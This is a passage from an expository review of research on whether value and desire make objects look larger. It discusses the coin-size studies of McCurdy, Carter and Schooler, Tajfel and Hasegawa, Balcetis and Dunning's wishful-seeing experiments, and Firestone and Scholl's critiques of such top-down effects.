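McCurdy proposed an explanation of the steeper slope that doesn't depend on people wanting the coins. People who use money have a schema of coin sizes, which is a general representation built up from past experience and stored in memory. McCurdy suggested that this schema exaggerates the differences between coins, so that people judge small coins to be smaller than they are and large coins to be larger, while still keeping them in the right order.

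Such an error would be useful because exaggerating the differences makes coins of similar size easier to tell apart. Someone paying for a newspaper has to know that the dime is smaller than the penny, but hardly ever needs to know the width of either in millimeters. McCurdy suggested that this exaggeration should occur wherever people must distinguish objects in a series that differ by small steps, and that people might not need it for a series of a few very different objects.

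Much of the evidence came from a 1913 study that predated the dispute. G. C. Myers gave people a sheet of cardboard with circles from 9 to 44 millimeters wide and asked them to pick out the sizes of American coins from memory. The nearly 60 fifth-graders chose, on average, 15 millimeters for the dime and 34 for the half dollar, a difference of 19 millimeters. The true difference is 12.7. Carter and Schooler's children, working from memory, put the two coins 18 millimeters apart. Bruner and Goodman's put them about 17 or 21.5 millimeters apart, depending on the meaning of "size". In each study, the average estimates kept all five coins in the right order. The agreement is impressive because Myers's pupils chose from drawn circles, while the children in the other two studies adjusted the size with a knob.

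The account also predicts that people should be least accurate from memory, where they have only the schema. They should do better with the coin in view and best with a plain disc, for which they have no schema. Carter and Schooler found this order, with average errors (ignoring direction) of 1.7 millimeters for remembered coins, 1.4 for coins in view and 0.7 for discs.

Seeing the coin helped surprisingly little. McCurdy thought that people seldom look closely at an object they know, because recognizing it is enough to remind them of what they already believe about it. An earlier experiment by Bolles and Bailey was consistent with this, since people who saw familiar objects estimated their sizes hardly any better than people who only heard them named.

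If this is right, a child could see a quarter at its true size and still match the light partly to a remembered quarter, which would be response bias. If the remembered size changed how the coin looked, the error would be in the internal estimate. Neither explanation requires a motive. McCurdy's evidence doesn't distinguish between them, and both would produce the same knob settings.

McCurdy also did not rule out value altogether. People have reason to tell coins apart because they are worth different amounts, so value may well help to form the schema. An older study suggests that value can affect an estimate even when there is nothing to look at. In 1906, Robert MacDougall asked schoolgirls, with no bills in front of them, how many bills would weigh as much as a silver dollar. He asked some about one-dollar bills and others about ten-dollar bills. The true answer is about 20 for both. The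 average guess was lower for ten-dollar bills in all four grades, as if each bill were heavier, but in one grade the averages were 98 and 97. Some guesses were around 10,000, which makes averages a poor summary, and the medians differed in only two grades.

Developmental evidence later gave the schema account some support. In *Age Changes in Size-Value Phenomena*, Baker, Rierdan and Wapner (1973) accepted that effects of this general kind are replicable but found no agreement on their cause. They predicted how the effects should change with age under three competing explanations, and the results of two studies favored the schema account.

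However, the children in Carter and Schooler's study also stretched the series of gray cardboard discs, though less than the coins. A coin schema should not affect judgments of the discs unless the children noticed that they were the sizes of coins. Some of the stretching therefore probably comes from the matching task or from the way children judge any series of circles.

The schema account explains the original experiment less well than the later studies. The children in the original experiment were less accurate with the coins in front of them than from memory, which is the reverse of what McCurdy predicted. They also overestimated the size of every coin, whereas a stretched series should have led them to underestimate the small ones. McCurdy acknowledged the reversal and said that the hypothesis could not account for emotional disturbances, since excitement might lead a child to make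 large, careless adjustments. But McCurdy found no sign that Bruner and Goodman had done anything to excite the children.

### Familiarity with coins

Another explanation is that the poor children misjudged coins because they had handled fewer of them. Psychologists sometimes credit this idea to McCurdy's 1956 paper, but McCurdy discusses how remembered sizes affect everyone's estimates there and never proposes that poor children had less experience with money.

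On the familiarity account, experience makes people accurate, whereas McCurdy thought it supplies a schema that can make them less accurate than they would be with an unfamiliar object. That was McCurdy's explanation for why the discs gave the best results. On this view, a child who had seldom held a half dollar might judge its size more accurately because they would have to look at it properly. McCurdy also allowed that a carefully developed schema could be accurate. The two accounts could therefore be combined, since a poor child with a crude schema might do worse than a rich child with a good one, but McCurdy did not propose this.

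It is reasonable to suspect that the rich and poor children in the 1947 experiment differed in how familiar they were with the coins. This could explain why the gap between the groups widened with the coins' value, since poor children had presumably handled half dollars much less often than pennies. But unfamiliarity does not explain why the children overestimated the sizes. A child who is unsure how large a coin is should sometimes set the light too wide and sometimes too narrow, which would spread the settings out without raising their average.

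If anything, unfamiliarity seems to make people underestimate a coin's size, as they did at first with the new Irish coin. Molz describes a similar result from Germany in December 2001, just before euro coins entered circulation, when people underestimated the size of the new coins relative to the familiar marks. Molz attributes this to the euro's poor reputation at the time, so it is weaker evidence about familiarity than the Irish study, which tracked estimates of a coin's size as people got used to it.

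Children who knew the coins less well should also have found it harder to judge them from memory, since a child holding a coin can make up for inexperience by looking. Carter and Schooler's poor children did make larger errors from memory. But the poor children in the 1947 experiment did better from memory than with the coins in their hands, so the familiarity account fits the repetition but not the original result it was meant to explain.

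## Experiments that changed an object's value

An experimenter can change an object's value instead of comparing rich and poor children, and can then assign children to groups at random or measure the same child before and after the change. The object stays the same size, so T is constant, and the children's backgrounds cannot explain why their reports changed. This design removes many confounds, but it doesn't separate I from S, and the procedure that creates the value may also excite the children, give them practice or give them hints about what the experimenter expects.

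### Poker chips and hypnosis

Bruner and Rodrigues trusted a 1949 experiment by Lambert, Solomon and Watson more than comparisons of social class. As McCurdy describes it, children aged three to five turned a crank to get a poker chip, then put the chip in a slot to get candy. A control group turned a crank and got the candy directly. Over ten days, the first group earned rewards either 10 or 50 times. Those children then judged the chip significantly larger than they had at the start. When the experimenters made the chips worthless by stopping the candy, which psychologists call extinction, the estimates fell.

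The fall in the chip's estimated size is the most useful part of the result because it suggests that value, rather than familiarity or practice, affected the estimates. When the candy stops, the chip loses its value, but the children still know it well and have had practice at judging it. Lambert and Lambert obtained similar results in 1953 with a modified version of the experiment, so the effect has a better replication record than the gap between rich and poor children's estimates.

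But the control group's estimates also rose slightly, even though those children had never bought anything with a chip. McCurdy suspected that the game had put both groups in a good mood and that excited small children make large, careless adjustments. The excitement would be greatest for children who associated the chip with candy, and it would fade when the candy stopped. Response bias could therefore produce the same rise and fall in estimates as a change in perceived size. McCurdy admitted that the evidence for excitement enlarging estimates was little more than everyday observations, such as people's handwriting changing size with their mood. One test would be to have the same excited child judge a valuable chip and a worthless one, since general excitement should enlarge both estimates.

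In 1951 Ashley, Harper and Runyon hypnotized adults, suggested to them that they were poor or rich, and had them adjust a spot of light to match the size of coins. People made the spot larger when they believed they were poor than when they believed they were rich. Because each person was tested in both conditions, differences in upbringing could not have produced the result.

Demand characteristics could explain the result, though. Telling hypnotized subjects that they are poor is close to telling them to behave like poor people, and a subject who thinks that coins impress the poor can act on that belief by turning a knob. The experiment is better than the 1947 comparison at ruling out confounds between groups, but probably worse at ruling out response bias.

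### Dollar signs and swastikas

In 1948, Bruner and Leo Postman varied the value of discs by marking them with a positive symbol (a dollar sign), a negative one (a swastika) or a neutral one (diagonal lines). Arstila calculates from their results that people overestimated the size of all the discs, including the neutral ones, by an average of 11.6 percent. They overestimated the discs with dollar signs and swastikas by only 2.8 percentage points more than the neutral discs. If the three symbols count equally in the average, people overestimated even the neutral discs by nearly 10 percent, so most of the error had nothing to do with value. Bruner and Postman did not test whether the 2.8-point difference was statistically significant.

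Desire also has trouble explaining the swastika result. Few Americans probably wanted a swastika in 1948, yet people overestimated the size of discs with swastikas more than the size of neutral discs. Arstila suggests that the dollar sign and the swastika attracted more attention than diagonal lines did.

Klein, Schlesinger and Meister repeated the experiment in 1951 and found no such effect. They attributed the earlier result to how the experimenters had asked for size judgments. They also found that people differed widely, and warned that averages could hide strong effects of value in individuals. That is possible, but if value makes a disc look larger to one person and smaller to another, the original claim that value makes things look larger is wrong as a general rule. An experimenter would also have to test each person repeatedly to show that the differences were more than noise.

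Van Ulzen, Semin and colleagues (2007), in *Affective stimulus properties influence size perception and the Ebbinghaus illusion*, asked people to judge the size of circles that were blank or contained a positive, neutral or negative picture. People judged circles with negative pictures to be larger than those with positive or neutral ones. Positive pictures did not make circles look larger. A second experiment gave the same results with the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which a circle looks smaller among large circles and larger among small ones. The illusion was weakest when the central circle had a negative picture and the surrounding circles had positive pictures or none. Van Ulzen and colleagues think negative pictures draw more attention. If wanting money makes coins look larger, positive pictures, rather than negative ones, should have made the circles look larger.

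People also judged circles with any kind of picture to be smaller than blank ones. This undermines Arstila's suggestion, drawn from the same study, that the children of 1947 overestimated coins partly because the coins had designs and the control discs did not. If coins work like these circles, their designs should have made them seem smaller than the discs.

### The new Irish coin

The poker chips were worth a little candy for a few days, whereas Ireland's decimalization gave people a new coin that they used for years. They first underestimated its size and later overestimated it. Smith and colleagues collected size estimates for four coins from three separate groups of people, tested just after the change, two years later and three years later.

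The new coin's diameter and face value did not change, so neither can explain the shift. Its purchasing power fell each year as Irish prices rose quickly in the early 1970s, so that cannot explain it either. The later groups were different people, who might have given larger estimates of everything, but this is less likely because even the earliest group overestimated the familiar coins.

Growing familiarity alone does not explain the change. Experience with a coin should make people's size estimates more accurate, so the error should have risen to about zero and stayed there. Instead, people went from underestimating the new coin to overestimating it, as they did the old ones.

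Familiarity may matter because people learn a coin's value by spending it. A new coin is at first a strange disc with a number on it, much like a poker chip before anyone has exchanged it for candy. If so, value and familiarity both contribute to the result, and neither explains it alone. McCurdy's idea of remembered sizes offers another explanation, since people have no schema for a new coin and may later form one that exaggerates its size. This schema would develop over the same years as the coin's learned value, so the change in the estimates can't be used to distinguish the two explanations.

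A coin that goes out of use would be a better test, because it loses its value while people still remember it. Smith and colleagues were interested in both withdrawn and new coins. If any of their familiar coins had gone out of use by the later tests, people went on overestimating the size of a coin they could no longer spend. That would suggest the overestimate came from a remembered size rather than the coin's current value. The result with poker chips was different, because children judged the chips smaller once the candy stopped.

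### Exaggerated differences in a series

In 1957 the social psychologist Henri Tajfel proposed an explanation that does not require anyone to want the coins. As The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, recounts, Tajfel reconciled several New Look findings with a single principle, accentuation, which operates within or between ordered series of objects. If the larger objects in a series are also the more valuable ones, value is an extra clue to which object is larger, and people exaggerate the differences in size. A simple version of the idea is

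judged size = m + k(x − m),

where x is an object's true size, m is a size near the middle of the series, and k is the amount of stretching. If k is 1, the estimates are accurate. If k is more than 1, people make the large objects too large and the small ones too small.

In Carter and Schooler's experiment with the objects in view, the true widths of the dime and the half dollar differed by 12.7 millimeters, and the children's settings differed by 17.1, so k is about 1.35. The matching discs differed by 13.1 millimeters and the children's settings for them by 15.3, so k is about 1.17. Under Tajfel's principle, the coins' value would explain why the children exaggerated the difference more for coins than for discs. The principle also allows for the children's underestimates of the small coins, which are hard to explain if value only makes objects look larger.

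In a 1963 experiment, Tajfel and A. L. Wilkes tested the principle by asking people to judge the lengths of eight lines. When the four shorter lines were labeled A and the four longer ones B, people exaggerated the difference between the longest A and the shortest B. A category label can therefore distort estimates even when people don't want one object more than another. Krueger (1994), who later revised the theory, traces it to studies of neutral subjects such as line lengths, the positions of nonsense syllables and the averages of series of numbers.

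Magnification and accentuation predict opposite results when smaller objects are more valuable. *money looms larger to powerless* (Bownds, 2010) describes a study that tested this. The experimenters made some people feel powerless by priming them with an episode or giving them a role. These people overestimated the size of quarters and poker chips compared with people who felt powerful and with a baseline group. But when smaller objects were worth more, the powerless people drew the valued objects smaller, whereas they should have drawn them larger if desire magnified whatever people wanted.

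Motive may still have played a part. The bias was stronger when more money was at stake, and differences in how much people valued the objects statistically accounted for it. In the formula, feeling powerless might increase k, while the order of the series determines which objects grow and which shrink. But we can't tell from the drawings whether the objects looked different, because a person who has just learned that small means valuable may draw a valuable object small to convey its value.

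The Irish results fit accentuation less well. When the smaller of two coins was worth more, people overestimated its size more, which sometimes reduced the difference between the two instead of exaggerating it. The reason may be that large coins are usually worth more, whereas in the experiment with powerless people, small objects were worth more by design. *Reverse Engineering Cash*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, describes an analysis of 1,132 coins from 182 modern currencies. It found a logarithmic relationship between size and value, in which each doubling of value adds about the same amount to a coin's size. People who have learned this pattern and are unsure how wide a coin is could sensibly guess that a valuable coin is wide. They would then overestimate the width of a small but valuable coin even without wanting the coin.

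### Interference between number and size

Arstila's preferred explanation, that numbers interfere with judgments of size, fits the Irish results more easily, because a coin with a larger number should seem larger whatever its true size. Numbers also interfere with judgments of other magnitudes, such as time. When two numbers appear for the same length of time, people report that the larger one lasted longer. The interference also grows with the difference between the magnitudes, so a half dollar should differ more from a penny than a nickel does. The dime is hard to explain this way, because ten is more than one or five, yet the children in Carter and Schooler's study set the dime smaller than its matching disc.

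In *The Size-Value Compatibility Effect*, Hasegawa (2020) tested for interference between value and size in preregistered experiments with two Japanese coins. The 100-yen coin is worth ten times as much as the 10-yen coin but is slightly narrower (22.6 millimeters against 23.5). Participants first handled both coins so that they knew the real sizes were similar. They then saw pictures of the two coins side by side on a screen, with the marks of value erased and one picture about 11 percent wider than the other. Each coin was the wider one in half of the trials. Participants pressed a key as fast as they could to indicate which picture was larger or, in other blocks, smaller.

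The first experiment had 24 participants. The second had 48 and used gray pictures of equal average brightness, in case color had affected the results. In both, people took about 60 milliseconds longer to answer when the less valuable coin was wider. When Hasegawa's second group looked for the larger picture, for instance, they took 516 milliseconds on these trials and 456 on the others, and their error rate rose from 1.0 to 2.6 percent. The delay persisted through hundreds of trials, although value was irrelevant to the task. Hasegawa concludes that people find it hard not to think of valuable things as big.

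The low error rates limit how much value could have enlarged the coins, although the delay itself does not measure apparent size. If "size" meant diameter in 1947, the children set the penny 16 percent too wide and the dime 29 percent too wide, which exaggerated the dime's width relative to the penny's by about 11 percent. The dime is worth ten times as much as the penny, the same ratio as between Hasegawa's coins. If value had affected Hasegawa's participants as much, it would have canceled the 11 percent difference on the screen whenever the cheaper coin was wider, and they would have had to guess. They were right more than 95 percent of the time. If "size" meant area in 1947, an equally strong effect would have canceled about half of the difference, which should still have made the task noticeably harder. However, adults looking at pictures may differ from children holding money.

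Hasegawa used only one coin of each value, so differences in the coins' designs could have affected the result, even with gray pictures. The delay could also come from 100 being a larger number than 10, or from 100 yen being more money. It may not come from desire, because people can know which coin is worth more without wanting it.

An object's size can also interfere with judgments of its value. In *Count on the €uro!*, Politi, Cruise and colleagues (2024) asked 35 adults whether the total value of a set of euro coins on a screen was above or below a reference amount. People did better when the coins had their real relative sizes than when all were the same size or the sizes were inverted. This could be partly because coins of the wrong size look strange and are harder to recognize. Politi and colleagues warn that direct comparisons of two objects, like those in Hasegawa's experiments,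 may exaggerate people's reliance on visible properties such as size.

Interference could change the internal estimate or only the report. Arstila leans toward the report, because brain scans link the interference to the inferior frontal gyrus and the intraparietal cortex. Both regions lie outside the ventral pathway, where activity tracks what people consciously see. Liao and colleagues, however, cite a study that found signals about an object's value in the visual cortex. But such signals do not show that the object looks larger, and an effect that starts elsewhere in the brain might still reach vision.

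### Coins that disappear before the answer

Liao and colleagues studied when an object's value affects judgments of its size. They expected cognitive penetration, in which a belief or desire changes perception itself, to occur when thinking has priority over seeing. Their three experiments, all with Chinese university students, varied whether the object was still visible when the students judged its size.

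In the first experiment, 30 students saw pictures of an American one-dollar coin and a Japanese one-yen coin for three quarters of a second. After the coins vanished, the word "size" or "value" appeared, and the students pressed a key to choose the coin that was larger or worth more. The coins were the same size in 220 of the 300 trials that asked about size. Liao and colleagues report that students tended to choose the dollar as the larger coin. They plot these choices, but the statistical tests they report for this experiment concern reaction times. The students took 20 milliseconds longer to judge size than value. Liao and colleagues treat this delay as proof that value affected the size judgments, but it is weak proof, because students could have been slower simply because there is no right answer when the coins are equal.

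In the second experiment, 29 students used the arrow keys to adjust a circle to match the size of one of two coins, which both stayed on the screen. Of the three experiments, this one is closest to the original light box. The coin's value had no detectable effect on the circle's size (F(1,27) = 0.947, p = 0.339). F compares the variation due to the coin's value with the variation expected from noise, and noise alone tends to produce an F near 1.

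A null result of this kind doesn't show that the effect is zero. The F value implies a difference of about one standard error, in one direction or the other, and a 95 percent confidence interval around it would reach about three standard errors. With 28 people, that is a little over half of the standard deviation between individuals. The data therefore count against a large, consistent effect but leave room for a modest one. (The published degrees of freedom fit 28 students and two coin sizes, although the experiment had 29 students and three sizes.)

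In the third experiment, which again removed the object, another 29 students saw two empty circles of different sizes for 300 milliseconds. Question marks then replaced the circles for 750 milliseconds, followed by a one-yuan coin in one position and a half-yuan coin in the other. The students had learned that each circle was worth the coin that appeared in its place. They then judged which circle was larger or which was worth more, depending on a cue word. When the larger circle was also the more valuable one, they were 32 milliseconds faster and 7 percentage points more accurate.

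Liao and colleagues conclude that thought and sensory input compete for limited mental resources. While a coin is visible, sensory input is strong enough to keep the coin's value from affecting judgments of its size, but value can affect them once the coin is gone. They describe the students in the third experiment as "prone to perceive high-value objects as larger".

The order of events in that experiment makes this description hard to accept. The circles had no value while they were visible, and the coins appeared only after the circles had been gone for three quarters of a second. Value could have changed how the students remembered the circles or which key they pressed, but not how the circles looked when they saw them.

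The students may also have sometimes answered the wrong question, because the cue word switched between size and value and they had less than a second to respond. Suppose someone mistakenly answers the question about value in 7 percent of the trials about size. The answer will still be correct if the larger circle is also the more valuable one, but wrong if it isn't. These mistakes alone would make accuracy 7 points lower when the larger circle is the less valuable one. The same kind of mistake would affect answers about value in the same way, and Liao and colleagues found no significant difference between the two kinds of question in the effect on either speed or accuracy.

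Guessing could explain the first experiment. A student who sees two equal coins but has to call one larger needs some way to choose. The students had to be ready for a question about value in every trial, so the key for the dollar was a natural choice. Liao and colleagues partly concede this, writing that the first experiment strictly shows an influence on perceptual decisions and does not prove cognitive penetration.

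The experiments differed in more ways than whether the coins were visible. The students made quick choices between two objects in the first and third experiments, but adjusted a single circle in the second. The coins and the measures changed too. Perhaps most important, only the first and third experiments asked about value. Liao and colleagues included those questions in the third experiment to keep students from ignoring the coins' value, as students in the second could. They acknowledge that the second experiment's matching task may have been unsuitable for detecting cognitive penetration.

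Other evidence suggests the opposite, that seeing an object increases the bias. In the study that Bownds describes, powerless people were more biased when the object was physically present, and the poor children in the 1947 experiment made larger errors with the coins in their hands than from memory. To isolate the effect of visibility, an experimenter would have to keep the coins, questions and way of answering the same, and change only whether the coins stayed in view.

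## Experiments that try to separate seeing from saying

The New Look's experiments with words had the same weakness as its coin experiments. Some psychologists had proposed that people protect themselves from upsetting sights by failing to recognize them, which they called perceptual defense. In 1949 Elliott McGinnies reported that people took longer to detect taboo words than positive ones, as the theory predicted. But people reported the words aloud, so the delay could have come at any point between seeing a word and saying it.

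Balcetis and Dunning (2006), in *See What You Want to See*, summarize two of the critics' objections. People may have recognized a taboo word immediately and then hesitated out of surprise or embarrassment. The taboo words were also less familiar, which could have made them harder to recognize whether or not they upset anyone. Embarrassment would delay the report (S), while unfamiliarity would delay recognition itself, but as a confound rather than a defense. The original results fit either explanation as well as they fit McGinnies's.

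Such objections became so common that in 1974 Matthew Erdelyi called "artifact" the descriptive term "par excellence" for the New Look, as Firestone and Scholl recount. They also write that later researchers could reproduce the distortion of coin sizes only when people judged from memory. This goes too far, because children in Carter and Schooler's study still exaggerated the size differences between coins more than those between discs when the objects were in view. Psychologists abandoned the New Look idea that motives influence what people see, but other ideas survived, such as the influence of context and expectation.

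### Letters, numbers and orange juice

That idea came back around the start of this century. Firestone and Scholl count more than 175 papers since 1995 reporting that beliefs, desires, emotions and the like affect what people see. The best-known experiments on desire, by Emily Balcetis and David Dunning, used ambiguous pictures and distances instead of coins. These experiments did not compare rich and poor children, so they could not have restored the 1947 result even if they had fully succeeded.

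In their first experiment, Balcetis and Dunning told 88 Cornell students that a computer would assign them a drink, either fresh orange juice or a lumpy, green, foul-smelling "organic veggie smoothie". For some students a letter on the screen meant juice and a number meant the smoothie, and for the rest it was the other way around. Then, for 400 milliseconds, the screen showed a figure that people can read as either B or 13. A staged computer crash followed, and the experimenter asked whether anything had appeared before it.

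Balcetis and Dunning left out 25 students, including 15 who had noticed that the figure was ambiguous. The other 63 answered as follows.

| | Said B | Said 13 | Said nothing appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter meant juice (25 students) | 18 | 0 | 7 |
| Number meant juice (38 students) | 9 | 23 | 6 |

Of the 50 students who named a character, 41 named the one that would get them the juice.

The participants might have lied about what they saw. To check, Balcetis and Dunning repeated the procedure with 28 new students and an unmistakable B or 13. All 28 reported the character correctly, including the 14 for whom it meant drinking the smoothie.

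This control is stronger evidence than its size suggests. Suppose a proportion p of students see a B regardless of what they hope for, and anyone who sees the character they didn't want lies with probability q. Students who hope for a letter then say "B" with probability p + (1 − p)q, and students who hope for a number say it with probability p(1 − q). The difference between the two is q, whatever p is. In the main experiment, 100 percent of the first group and 28 percent of the second said "B", leaving out those who said nothing had appeared. If lying alone explained these results, q would be about 72 percent. At that rate, the chance that all 14 students in the control would tell the truth is less than one in a million.

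But people may be more willing to misreport a doubtful glimpse than a clear letter. A student who wasn't sure what had appeared could report the character they hoped for without feeling dishonest. Anyone who had seen the unwanted character could also avoid reporting it by answering "nothing", and 7 of the 25 students who hoped for a letter gave that answer.

### A horse or a seal

The next experiment used a drawing that looks like the head of a horse or the whole body of a seal. Students played a computer game in which farm animals earned points and sea creatures lost them, or the reverse. A positive final score meant eating jelly beans, and a negative one meant eating partly liquefied canned beans. Balcetis and Dunning rigged the scores so that only one of the two animals could save the student from the canned beans in the last round, and then showed the drawing. Of the 21 students who needed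 a horse, 14 reported a horse, and of the 22 who needed a seal, 16 reported a seal.

The students may just have expected a good animal after a run of bad ones. In a control experiment, 40 others acted as proofreaders while following the same game, with nothing to eat at the end. The point values did not significantly affect what they saw, so the run of bad scores was not enough to produce the effect.

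The control also provides a baseline, since 27 of the 40 proofreaders (68 percent) saw a horse with nothing at stake. Among students who needed a horse, the figure was 67 percent, so hoping for a horse apparently had no effect. The whole effect came from the students who needed a seal, 73 percent of whom reported one, compared with 33 percent of the proofreaders. A general tendency to see what one wants should have worked in both directions, although groups of about 20 are too small to rule out a moderate effect. Perhaps the students who needed a seal searched the drawing for one and so found the less obvious reading.

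A third experiment, with 79 students, added a measure that was harder to fake. After the drawing disappeared, the screen stayed blank for half a second and then showed a box labeled "farm animal" on the left and one labeled "sea creature" on the right. A hidden camera recorded where the students looked first. Of those who hoped for a farm animal, 63 percent looked first at the farm box and 14 percent at the sea box. Of those who hoped for a sea creature, 31 percent looked first at the farm box and 42 percent at the sea box. The rest looked down at their score sheets.

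Balcetis and Dunning argue that first eye movements happen too early to be influenced by conscious calculation. If so, the result counts against deliberate misreporting. But the students were looking for the box they had to click, so their first glance was already part of giving an answer. A student unsure of the animal might look toward the box they hoped was right. On earlier trials with clear pictures, students looked first at the correct box 86 percent of the time, which shows that the measure works when there is no doubt.

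In one of these experiments, students saw the horse-seal drawing for one second while, for example, farm animals meant orange juice and sea creatures meant the smoothie. Before they answered, the experimenter pretended to have made a mistake and swapped the rewards. A student who was choosing an answer to get the juice should now have said "seal". Instead, students tended to report the animal they had wanted while the drawing was on the screen, in this case the horse, although it now meant the smoothie.

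This excludes any strategy that students chose after hearing about the swap, which is the most obvious form of response bias. But a student could still have glimpsed an unclear shape, decided within the second that it was a horse, and then honestly stuck to that answer. The swap also came too late to change which parts of the drawing the student had looked at, or which animal the student had been thinking about. In another of the experiments, students recognized words such as "cowboy" and "saddle" faster when farm animals meant a reward. The reward had evidently made them think of horses, which people can do without wanting one.

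### Two images at once, and beanbags

Balcetis and Dunning later turned to binocular rivalry, which occurs when each eye receives a different image. People usually see one image at a time rather than a mixture, and they cannot choose which appears first. The experimenters used colored goggles to show a letter to one eye and a number to the other for 300 milliseconds. One type of character earned points toward a cash raffle, and the other lost them. Participants mostly reported the character that earned points.

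In a commentary on Firestone and Scholl's article, Balcetis and Shana Cole give two reasons to believe these reports. Participants gained points for reporting everything they saw and lost points for leaving anything out. They were also no less likely to report a character that lost points than a neutral one, although someone trying to maximize winnings would have avoided reporting it. The first argument is weaker because the experimenters could not check what anyone had seen and never told participants how large the bonus for accuracy was. Even if the reports were honest, it is unclear whether the reward changed which image won the rivalry or helped people recognize a brief image of the kind they had in mind.

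Another experiment had people throw a beanbag instead of estimating a distance in words. The experimenters taped a gift card to the floor and offered it to the person whose beanbag landed closest. If a valuable card looks closer than it is, people should throw too short. Throws at a $25 card fell about 9 inches short, while throws at a worthless card tended to land on target. Dunning and Balcetis argued that people who wanted the card had good reason to throw accurately, so the short throws must have come from misjudging the distance.

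But the $25 card also gave people more reason to plan their throws than the worthless card did. They might have expected the bag to bounce forward, or feared that a throw past the card would not count. Frank Durgin and colleagues found that people threw farther when told to hit the target than when told to land closest to it. Balcetis and Cole reply that Durgin's team never varied the target's value, so its results show that strategy can affect throws, but not that it explained the original result. That criticism is fair, but the claim that people saw the distance wrongly depends on ruling out strategy, which the original experiment doesn't do.

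Cole and Balcetis had people throw a beanbag at a picture frame that held either a $100 bill or nothing. The throw had no effect on whether they won the money, so they had no reason to plan it around the rules of a contest. Firestone and Scholl point out that people felt more energized when they saw the bill, which could have changed how they threw.

Firestone and Scholl also dispute that actions directly reveal perception. They give the example of a car's side mirror, which makes objects look farther away than they are. An experienced driver may see an object in the mirror as 20 feet away but know it is only 15. If asked to throw a ball to it, the driver would presumably allow for the mirror. A throw, like a knob setting or a spoken number, is a report that can include corrections for what the person knows or believes.

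### Six pitfalls

Firestone and Scholl group the alternative explanations for such findings into six pitfalls. For each, they give at least one case in which a new experiment changed the interpretation of an earlier one.

| Pitfall | How it can mislead | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Looking only for confirmation | Nobody checks whether the effect also appears where the theory says it should not | People rate a room as darker after recalling a bad deed, even on a scale that should look darker too |
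| Judgment | People see correctly but draw a different conclusion | Poor dart throwers judged the target smaller, but not after experimenters blamed the darts |
| Demand and response bias | People guess the purpose and answer to suit it | People who wore an unexplained heavy backpack called a hill steeper |
| Low-level differences | The pictures differ in shading or shape as well as meaning | One face looked darker than another even when blurring hid their races |
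| Attention | People look at or attend to different things | Good golfers judged the hole larger, but not if something hid it during the stroke |
| Memory | A word or object is easier to recognize, not easier to see | Moral words seemed to stand out, but so did words about clothing |

Researchers flashed words for about a twentieth of a second and found that people identified moral words such as "illegal" more reliably than nonmoral words such as "limited". They concluded that moral words reach awareness more easily. But the moral words were related to each other and the other words had little in common, so reading "law" could have brought "justice" to mind. Firestone and Scholl found the same advantage for words about clothing, such as "robe" and "slippers", which presumably have no special moral importance.

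The backpack case led to the sharpest exchange about demand. Durgin's team told some people that the backpack held equipment for monitoring them, and the effect on their slope estimates disappeared. Among people who got no explanation, only those who had guessed the hypothesis showed the effect. Balcetis and Cole object that a cover story introduces a new demand rather than removing demand. Firestone and Scholl answer that people with the cover story gave the same estimates as people with no backpack at all. The objection works only if the hill looked steeper to people with the cover story and the story made them lower their answers by exactly enough to hide it. That would be a remarkable coincidence, and Balcetis and Cole give no reason to expect it.

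Balcetis and Cole make a better case for experiments in which people cannot easily tell which answer the experimenter wants. In one, each person saw either chocolate or dog feces and had to stand at a fixed distance from it. If chocolate looks closer than it is, people should stand farther from it, which is the opposite of what most people would guess. Firestone and Scholl reply that nobody can know what participants guessed without asking them, and that people in the backpack study worked out its purpose even though each took part in only one condition. People in the chocolate experiment may also have given the answer they thought was wanted, but nobody has shown that this produced the result.

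The face example concerns knowledge rather than desire, but it shows how hard it is to match two pictures. Daniel Levin and Mahzarin Banaji made images of a Black face and a White face with the same average brightness, and the Black face looked darker. In *Can you experience ‘top-down’ effects on perception?* (2014), Firestone and Scholl blurred the images until most people could no longer tell that the races differed. Of the 65 observers who said the races looked the same and passed the other checks, 72 percent still chose the Black face as darker or the White face as lighter. In three further experiments, the figure was between 61 and 66 percent. Shading can therefore make one face look darker even when viewers don't know its race, although race may still add to the effect when the faces are clear.

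They chose this case because readers could look for the effect themselves, which they say is almost unique among such claims. If money looks closer than it is, a $100 bill should look closer than a $1 bill beside it, but it doesn't. They admit this is not proof, since much of vision happens unconsciously. Wishful seeing could also depend on a real chance of winning the bill, which a reader with two bills on a table does not have.

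They object that attention could explain the result of the B/13 experiment. People can often switch between the two readings of an ambiguous figure by attending to different parts of it. If hoping for a 13 led students to look at the gap between the 1 and the 3, they would have seen a 13 without any change in how vision works. Balcetis and Dunning did record eye movements in the horse-seal experiment, but only after the drawing had disappeared.

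Diane Beck and John Clevenger disagree that attention is so superficial. They cite evidence that when people search a film for humans or vehicles, the response of the whole ventral visual cortex shifts toward the category they are looking for. They see this as cognition changing vision, which is quite unlike turning off a light. Firestone and Scholl accept that attention can work in such rich ways, and limit their objection to simple shifts in where people look or what they look at. The disagreement is partly about what should count as an effect on perception, so it might not be settled even if an experiment on the B/13 figure showed that attention was responsible.

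### The El Greco test

El Greco painted unusually long figures, and some people once attributed this to an eye defect that stretched everything he saw. That explanation fails because the canvas would have looked stretched too. A figure painted in the correct proportions would have looked to him just as long as the model, so the defect should not have changed the proportions he painted.

Firestone and Scholl turned this mistake into a test. Suppose holding a wide rod makes doorway-like gaps look narrower, so a gap of width T looks gT wide, where g is less than 1. The person reports the gap's width by having the experimenter adjust something to a matching width, M.

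If the experimenter adjusts a measuring tape, which the rod does not affect, the person will accept the match when M = gT. The report will be too small, as the theory predicts.

If the experimenter adjusts a second gap, that gap looks narrower as well. The person will accept the match when gM = gT, which means M = T, so the theory now predicts no error.

Firestone and Scholl ran the experiment with the second gap, and people still reported narrower widths when they held the rod. They found the same pattern with the brightness of rooms. In the original study, people who had recalled an unethical act rated the room as darker on a numerical scale. Firestone and Scholl replaced the numbers with patches of gray, which should also have looked darker if the memory changed what people saw, but people who had recalled an unethical act still chose a darker patch.

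In both cases the effect appeared where there should have been none if perception had changed. This gives the test an advantage over most attempts to disprove an effect, which depend on failing to find one. The experimenter also doesn't need to know the true cause. For the rod, later experiments pointed to demand.

The conclusion depends on any distortion being the same for both gaps. Leor Hackel and 15 colleagues objected that people meant to walk through the first gap but not the second, so the rod might have narrowed only the first. Firestone and Scholl replied that they had asked people to imagine walking through both gaps on every trial. That answers the objection, although instructions can't guarantee that people imagined doing so.

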